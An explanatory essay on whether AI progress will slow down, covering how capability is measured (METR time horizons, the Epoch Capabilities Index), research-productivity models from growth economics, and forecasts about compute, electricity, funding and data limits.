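# Whether AI progress will slow down, and what papers on research productivity and economic growth can say about it

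## What counts as a slowdown, and how AI progress is measured

Developers build today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training a program, called a model, on very large amounts of text and other examples. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. The amount of calculation used in training has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, while researchers have kept finding methods that need less of it for the same result. Forecasters disagree about how long this pace can last. Some expect money, electricity or data to run short. Others expect the trend to hold, or to speed up as AI systems do more of the research behind their successors. A third group expects companies or governments to slow the work on purpose. People on every side cite economists, who have long studied how research effort leads to technical improvement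 and whether the same effort produces less improvement as a field matures.

Someone who says that AI is slowing down may have any of four claims in mind:

- The growth rate of a capability measure falls. New models still beat old ones, but the measure climbs more slowly than it did.
- Capability stops rising. New models do no better than the ones before them.
- The inputs grow more slowly. Developers add computers, researchers or money at a lower rate than in recent years, whatever happens to the models.
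- Usefulness in real work lags behind test scores. Models pass harder tests while offices and factories see little of it.

Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others. Developers could slow the growth of their spending and still release better models for some time. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is evidence about AI's usefulness, but it doesn't show how quickly the models themselves improved over the same period.

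### One series, several growth rates

Claims about a falling growth rate need the most care, because whether the rate is falling can depend on the units. For example, if a hypothetical capability index rises by ten points every year, its percentage growth rate falls even though its yearly gain in points stays the same.

| Year | Index | Growth on the year before | Same index, zero point moved by 90 | Growth on the year before | A second measure of the same models, in minutes |
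|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 10 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 110 | 10.0% | 20 | 100% | 4 |
| 2 | 120 | 9.1% | 30 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 130 | 8.3% | 40 | 33% | 64 |
| 4 | 140 | 7.7% | 50 | 25% | 256 |

Percentage growth in an index means little unless zero on the index stands for "none" of what it measures. The index in the table adds the same amount each year, but its percentage growth falls from 10 percent to 7.7 percent, which a commentator could report as a slowdown. Moving the zero point makes the growth rate fall from 100 percent to 25 percent instead, without changing anything about the models. The measure in the last column quadruples with every ten points of the index, so it shows no slowdown.

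The example resembles the two capability measures that forecasters quote most. METR's time horizon is related to the Epoch Capabilities Index in roughly the same way that the last column is related to the second.

### The measures, and what each leaves out

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI models, counted in operations. It has a true zero, so "twice as much" compute means twice as many operations. But a compute total doesn't show how good the data was or what the compute was used for. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of models that it released, and the rest on experiments. Outsiders also mostly have to guess at compute figures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates OpenAI's operations from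 its spending, using assumptions about which chips the company used, how busy it kept them and what it paid.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers usually can't observe A directly, so they infer it as the part of the rise in capability that added compute does not explain. Economists infer total factor productivity in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that added labour and capital do not explain. A can therefore include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*,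 add that a single number leaves out a lot of variation, since an innovation may save far more compute on large problems than on small ones, or help with a narrow test and hardly at all with a broad one.

Effective compute is the product of the two:

effective compute = training compute × A

If compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 12x. These round numbers are close to common estimates of the recent pace. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies 56 percent of that growth (ln 4 divided by ln 12) and algorithms the other 44 percent. If compute then stopped growing while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, the doubling time of effective compute would lengthen from 3.3 months to 7.6. That would be quite a sharp input slowdown but not a plateau, since effective compute would still triple each year.

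The identity cannot show whether A could keep tripling without more compute, which is an empirical question. Multiplying the two factors also makes sense only if a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues think that better methods in AI have so far helped more at larger scales. To show how much this could matter, they describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing in that case, capability would eventually stop growing too.

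Effective compute measures what goes into a model, while the most concrete measure of what a model can do is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the success rate on the curve is 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, put the 80 percent time horizon at roughly a fifth of that length.

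A time horizon of five hours means that a model has a 50 percent success rate on work that would take a person five unbroken hours, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, and the model usually finishes the tasks it can solve much sooner than a person would. The human times are rough, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they probably overstate what an expert would need, because the people in the trials know less about the task's setting than a professional does in ordinary work.

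METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes much of this uncertainty to the tasks, because there are only about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice among them often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction. The shape of the fitted curve also matters. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and as much as double the 80 percent horizon. An error that shifts every model by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, so a trend over several years is more reliable than a comparison of two recent releases. The horizon also mostly leaves out "messier" tasks with less structure.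 Models do much worse on these tasks, and much paid work is like them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader and more abstract. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built it to get round a practical nuisance: a benchmark, meaning a standard test for models, is too hard for all of them when it is new and too easy for the best of them a year or two later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale with the equation

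score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and by mid-2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

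The zero is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The unit is arbitrary too. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the paper, but on the public index Epoch AI set it to 150, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, to put the numbers in a convenient range. Saying that the index grew 5 percent is therefore meaningless, though a change in its slope may be meaningful.

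Ho and colleagues also found that scores on their capability index track the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the index came out, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so ten points corresponded to about a quadrupling, as in the table above. Steady linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

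Because the index is a single number, it hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models score higher than the index predicts on a well-known coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while the reverse is true of some of Google's Gemini models. Developers can also tune a model to popular tests, which would inflate its index score. The scale has no human baseline and no value that represents human-level AI, according to a comment under Epoch's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

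*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum essay, raises a more basic objection. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay replies that this equal spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, only shifted or stretched. People also design benchmarks around whatever separates current models, so a bend in the index could come from the tests. Treating time horizon as the true scale of capability doesn't solve the problem, because it would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 larger than all previous progress combined.

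The objection seems right about how far apart models are, but it matters less for how they rank. Any of these measures should show if new models stopped beating old ones, as long as its hardest tasks were still difficult enough to tell the models apart. A claim that progress has slowed or sped up depends much more on the choice of measure, so the measure needs to be stated.

### The idea production function

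None of these measures explains why algorithmic efficiency rises, or what would make it stop. For that, writers on AI have borrowed an equation from the economics of growth. Models of the early 1990s had made an economy's growth rate proportional to the number of its researchers. That number rose greatly over the twentieth century and growth did not speed up to match, as the economist Charles Jones (1995) pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. He proposed a modified version, which in the form now common for AI reads:

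dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises over time. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ and 1−β are elasticities, each giving the percentage change in the output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. So if λ is 0.75, one percent more research effort yields about 0.75 percent more improvement per year. A value of λ below one can reflect researchers duplicating each other's work.

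The meaning of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is above zero, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so a fixed research effort produces slower and slower growth. If β is zero, a fixed effort produces steady growth, as in the models Jones was criticising. If β is negative, discoveries help later research so much that growth speeds up even with a fixed effort. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes the same relationship but writes φ for 1−β and sets λ to one.

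Now let R grow at a constant rate. The growth rate of A can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction, R^λ and A^β, grow at the same pace. That requires

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

and so A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. With λ and β both positive, this steady state also pulls A back towards itself. If A runs ahead, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows; if A falls behind, progress picks up.

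The ratio λ/β is called the return to research because it gives the growth in technology per unit of growth in research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With these values, doubling research effort immediately raises the growth rate of technology by 68 percent, while doubling the level of technology divides that growth rate by more than five. The return is 0.31, so research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technology growth of 1.25 percent a year. If research effort in AI and the level of AI technology both tripled every year, the return would be one.

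How quickly a change in R shows up in A depends on how fast R was growing. With the economy-wide numbers, half of the adjustment to a new steady state takes about 23 years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it takes only months for AI, because compute has been growing so quickly. If they are right, a slowdown in AI research inputs would soon show up in AI progress.

Suppose that A and R have both been tripling every year, and R then stops growing. If R had kept tripling, A would have reached 243 times its starting level after five years. With R frozen and β equal to one, A reaches only 6.5 times that level, growing by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. With β at 0.5 (and λ at 0.5, so that the return to research is still one), it reaches 14 times. The path of A after R stops growing therefore depends on β as well as on the return to research. In both cases A keeps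 rising but no longer exponentially, which is Jones's conclusion for an economy whose population stops growing.

The estimated return to research depends heavily on what R includes. Whitfill and colleagues count only experimental compute, arguing that it may be the main limit on research. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research. Erdil and colleagues use computer chess to show how widely the definition can vary. R could cover only the people working on the leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, which lowers the estimated return for the same gains in A. Unlike a better chess engine, a better AI model can also do some of the research itself, in which case R rises with A.

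The dispute over a slowdown is therefore about which inputs will keep growing (training compute, experimental compute, human researchers, AI systems working as researchers) and what happens to A if some stop growing. Those who expect a slowdown think the scarce inputs will hold back the rest, while those who expect an acceleration think AI labour can keep R growing after the other inputs have levelled off.

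## The case that compute growth cannot last

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by only about 40 percent a year. Developers have made up the difference by spending more, training for longer and giving training a larger share of their chips, all of which have limits. People who expect a slowdown disagree mainly about which limit developers will reach first and how soon.

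### Longer waits at larger scales

An Epoch AI essay with figures from mid-2025 argues that investors are more likely to fund compute growth in steps than all at once. They would probably pay for a tenfold increase, then wait for the product and its revenue before deciding on the next step. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. If investors were sure that more compute would be profitable, they would put in everything at once. One economic model does recommend investing $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI finds it dubious. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

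How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a model to deploying it. Larger orders depend on slower industries:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
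| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The more computing power a developer wants, the longer it takes to get. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, at a few days' notice. A thousand GPUs running for two months can train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024. A developer that wants tens of thousands usually buys them and waits about half a year for delivery. Hundreds of thousands often need a new data centre, and a million or more may also need a new power plant. Beyond that, the chip factories have to expand. Their most important machines come largely from one company, ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. A new factory takes two and a half to three years to build, and permits can add to that time.

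The lead time for an investment in compute rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035 because the delays accumulate from one step to the next.

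These estimates are uncertain. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to take four to five years. Epoch AI also allows that a tenfold increase might add four months "instead of 8 months", which seems inconsistent with the year it uses elsewhere. Lead times could be shorter if developers applied for permits before they had funding, or if investors learned to judge a model's value before its release. Epoch AI still expects lead times to lengthen enough to slow the growth of compute.

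The argument applies to a laboratory's total compute, so it leaves room for training compute to grow faster if the laboratory devotes a larger share to training. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years this way. In a 2025 podcast, its researchers Sevilla and Edelman discussed the contribution of longer training runs, without which growth would be about 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Training runs already last several months, and extending them delays the product while better chips and methods become available. Even so, the two researchers expected a training run of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about a thousand times the size of the largest runs at the time.

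OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. Microsoft, however, cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

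Electricity could cause longer delays. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, one company would add about ten gigawatts in two years. According to Epoch AI, the largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Government approval also takes time. US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate.

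### Growth that depends on growing budgets

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, works out what happens if everything arrives on time but budgets stop growing. He compares the systems that developers use to train leading models, and extends the trend:

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
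| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projection | – | $770 billion |

The speed of these systems grows about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, their cost rises about 2.35-fold a year and calculation per dollar rises 1.4-fold. At 3.55-fold a year, compute would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028. Once budgets level off, compute can grow only as fast as calculation per dollar. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take some 22 years, until about 2050.

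Nesov considered the $140 billion system borderline plausible, and the $770 billion system implausible unless AI had become far more useful by then. The $140 billion system looks more plausible now that Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, though Amazon spreads that over many sites and customers. The $770 billion system would cost more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest this year.

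One commenter under the post estimated growth from chips instead of dollars. In that estimate, chips improve 1.35-fold a year, their number grows 1.65-fold, and the share of them in one training system rises 1.5-fold, which multiply to about 3.3. If the share then stops rising and the other two rates slow to 1.2 and 1.3, compute still grows 1.56-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. Commenters also expected Nvidia's large profit margins to shrink when demand weakens. Nesov replied that this could remove at most about 60 percent of a system's cost, a one-time gain that would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The commenters' points imply a milder slowdown, but compute would still grow much more slowly than it does now.

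For a while, a laboratory can also increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking chips from other users. By You's estimate, the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the combined speed of about 16 million Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably had less than half of the world total. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year while the world's roughly tripled.

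In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and keep growing their compute a third faster than the world total, their share reaches 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For the industry to quadruple its compute every year, annual investment would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

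He does not expect compute growth to stop abruptly in 2029. Suppose the world's total compute has just tripled in a year. If yearly spending then stays flat and each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, total compute grows 1.9-fold in the first flat year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Annual growth then falls gradually towards 1.3-fold.

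Supply already seems tight. Rental prices for GPUs rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Later in the year, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in twelve months. This may be slightly slower than the tripling in 2025, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But parts of the industry can still expand quickly. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter than in the second, and because more of them were powerful versions, the compute it shipped doubled.

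The factories may become a tighter limit later. A commenter on Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer of these chips. AI chips could take over the remaining capacity only as fast as suppliers could make the memory that holds a chip's data and the packaging that connects it to the rest of the machine. Another commenter expected factory capacity to run short around 2028.

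### The funding ceiling

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, and most of this goes on chips and data centres. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and if it kept growing at this pace it would soon reach a limit.

US gross domestic product (GDP) is about $32 trillion, so the middle of the range for 2026 is 2.3 percent of GDP. The table assumes that GDP grows 5 percent a year, including inflation. The first row uses the growth rate of the latest quarter, and the second row uses the roughly 70 percent a year that Epoch AI gives for large cloud companies.

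| Yearly growth in spending | Share of GDP in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | First year above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 2029 |
| 70% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 9.7% | 2030 |
| 40% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 2032 |
| 20% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 2038 |

Ten percent is an arbitrary threshold, and US GDP is only a rough point of comparison because these companies sell and build all over the world. Past booms give a sense of scale. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) puts the peak of the telecoms boom at 1.2 percent of US GDP in 2000 and the peak of the housing boom at 6.6 percent in 2005. Spending by large cloud companies was 0.3 percent of GDP in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025. If it keeps growing at 70 percent a year, it will pass the housing peak in 2029.

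Financial analysts expect spending to grow no faster than the economy after 2027. According to Slok, their consensus is that it will be about 3 percent of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. The analysts may be too cautious. The four companies raised their combined guidance for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion by July. Bank of America estimates that large cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is about 60 percent more than the four plan to spend in 2026, though the bank may be counting more companies.

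The companies are also investing nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. In the first nine months of 2026 the four invested $496.7 billion, up 93 percent, while their operations produced $498 billion, up only 24 percent, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. Citing the Financial Times, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. They can borrow, and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, but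 continued growth depends increasingly on the confidence of lenders and shareholders.

The best reply is that customers are paying. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' survey, reports that cloud revenue grew 103 percent at Google, 48 percent at Microsoft and 39 percent at Amazon in the third quarter, and that Amazon plans to invest well over $220 billion in 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reports in May put it close to $45 billion. OpenAI has argued that compute produces better models, which bring in revenue to pay for more compute, and it showed its own compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year.

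The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that compute caused the revenue. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he points out that halving a language model's prediction error takes about 20 doublings of compute, or a million times as much. It would be a strange coincidence if tripling compute also tripled revenue. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute a company can afford.

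Ord may be right about the cause, but either way the spending can continue as long as revenue keeps up. Revenue faces the same limit, however. If Anthropic's $45 billion in revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $3.6 trillion in 2030, close to a tenth of US GDP. Revenue growth can therefore postpone the limit by several years, but it removes it only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

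### What the extra compute buys

Compute could also keep growing but bring smaller gains. Developers use it in three main ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference is running the finished model, which can do better on hard problems if it produces more reasoning before answering.

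Pretraining needs text, and Nesov expects the supply to run out before the end of the decade. Many recent models use only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute but takes more data. A model that uses one part in 32 might need about 240 tokens of text for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses per token, against the 20 that an influential earlier study recommended. At the 240 ratio, a model trained on a 2026 system would need 400 trillion tokens. An unfiltered public archive of the web held about 240 trillion before 2023, and two developers reported using 36 and 40 trillion after filtering. Training on the same text up to five times works almost as well as using new text, and some benefit remains up to about 15 times. Repetition might therefore provide enough text for the 2026 model, but one trained on the projected 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens,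 or 100 trillion repeated 14 times. Developers could also use video or text written by models, but it is unclear how well these would substitute.

Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning could fill the gap. He cited a study in which models trained with it did better than their original versions when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but fell behind somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028, and the evidence since he wrote has gone somewhat against him. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) states that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

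In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) accepts that reinforcement learning works but argues that it has become too expensive to take much further. The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart for o3 roughly fits this rate.

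He then compares this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that the same gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, the same gain would take six factors of ten, or a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Developers could ignore this while reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute. If it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by about 9 percent. Once it equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 by July 2025. From there, Ord calculates, a gain as large as one GPT generation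 would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and then using five years of the world's electricity.

That would leave inference, where the company pays again each time someone uses the model. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the recent gains came from inference and that the growth of pretraining had already stalled.

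Epoch AI agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer reasoning, which costs money on every use, but argues that the cost of a given level of capability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year overall, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall because small, cheap models do especially well on them.

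This addresses the worry that AI will stay expensive to use better than the worry about progress at the frontier, because last year's abilities get cheaper but the next ones may still need far more compute. Epoch AI's other objection is more relevant to frontier progress. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods can change those slopes. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. If the same held for leading models, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, and his factor of a million to 1,000. His estimate therefore describes OpenAI's early reasoning models reasonably well but is a weak guide to later ones.

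A related dispute concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether METR's time horizons have grown only because developers spend more on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of each model with that of a person doing the same work. The ratio at the models' 50 percent time horizons had not risen from one leading model to the next. When Redwood Research capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. On that evidence, rising costs explain little of the trend in time horizons.

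Ord's overall forecast is milder than his figure of a million might suggest. In his discussion with Tremlett, he expects the contribution of growing compute to AI progress to fall to perhaps half of what it has been since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so steady progress in 2026 would be little evidence against him. He also thinks a new way of using compute could take over as the present ones run out, much as a series of different techniques kept computer chips improving for decades.

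### An earlier forecast of the same kind

Lohn and Musser made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. OpenAI researchers had found that the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. At Google's cloud prices, training a model on this trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. By the end of 2025, training a single model would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and perhaps already had.

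Compute growth did slow. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of compute in 2020, when matching the trend would have taken 20,000. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a computer that does a thousand trillion operations a second.) CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s than in most of the 2010s.

The slower growth was still very fast. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Nesov estimates that the Abilene system can train a model with 4 × 10²⁷. That is about 13,000 times as much in six years, or growth of nearly fivefold a year. Had the old trend continued, training compute would have reached over a thousand times the Abilene figure by mid-2026.

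Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what developers would do next. They expected a shift from ever larger models towards more efficient methods and specialised applications, and thought the slow arrival of GPT-4 might be an early sign of it, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Lohn and Musser also reported doubts about whether developers could spread training over many more chips. One of the largest models of 2021 used 4,480 GPUs, and by 2024 developers were training on about 100,000.

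Today's argument has the same form, with a slower trend and a later date. It gives good reason to think that fivefold annual growth will end, but much less reason to expect any particular rate afterwards. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the low end of what Sevilla and Edelman expect once training runs stop getting longer, it would still increase almost a hundredfold in five years. At Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year, it would increase about fivefold over the same period.

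## The case that the trend will hold or steepen

Capability measures have kept rising even as developers have changed how they build models. Until about 2024, most of the gains came from pretraining larger models on more text. Since then, many have come from reinforcement learning that trains models to reason before they answer. People who expect the trend to hold think the long record of steady improvement is a better guide to future progress than the limits of any one method, though they don't claim to know which method will come next. Lohn and Musser, for example, correctly predicted that compute growth would slow, but models kept improving.

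### How fast the measures have risen

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to the end of 2025. The later rate was about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8. Four OpenAI models that set new highs on the index show the change:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
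|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The comparison counts against a slowdown in 2026, but the small gap between the figures doesn't show that progress has sped up again, because they cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI also examined four capability metrics in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, which it attributed to reasoning models, according to the summary in *Our latest work*.

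METR's original paper found that the 50 percent time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more long tasks, and the result depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Extrapolated date of month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | mid-2028 |
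| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Five more doublings would bring that to roughly 167 hours, or a month of one person's work.

Measuring the trend from 2024 makes sense if training models to reason changed the pace of progress. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees two trends in METR's chart, with the faster one beginning in 2024. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher expects future models to follow the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as quickly.

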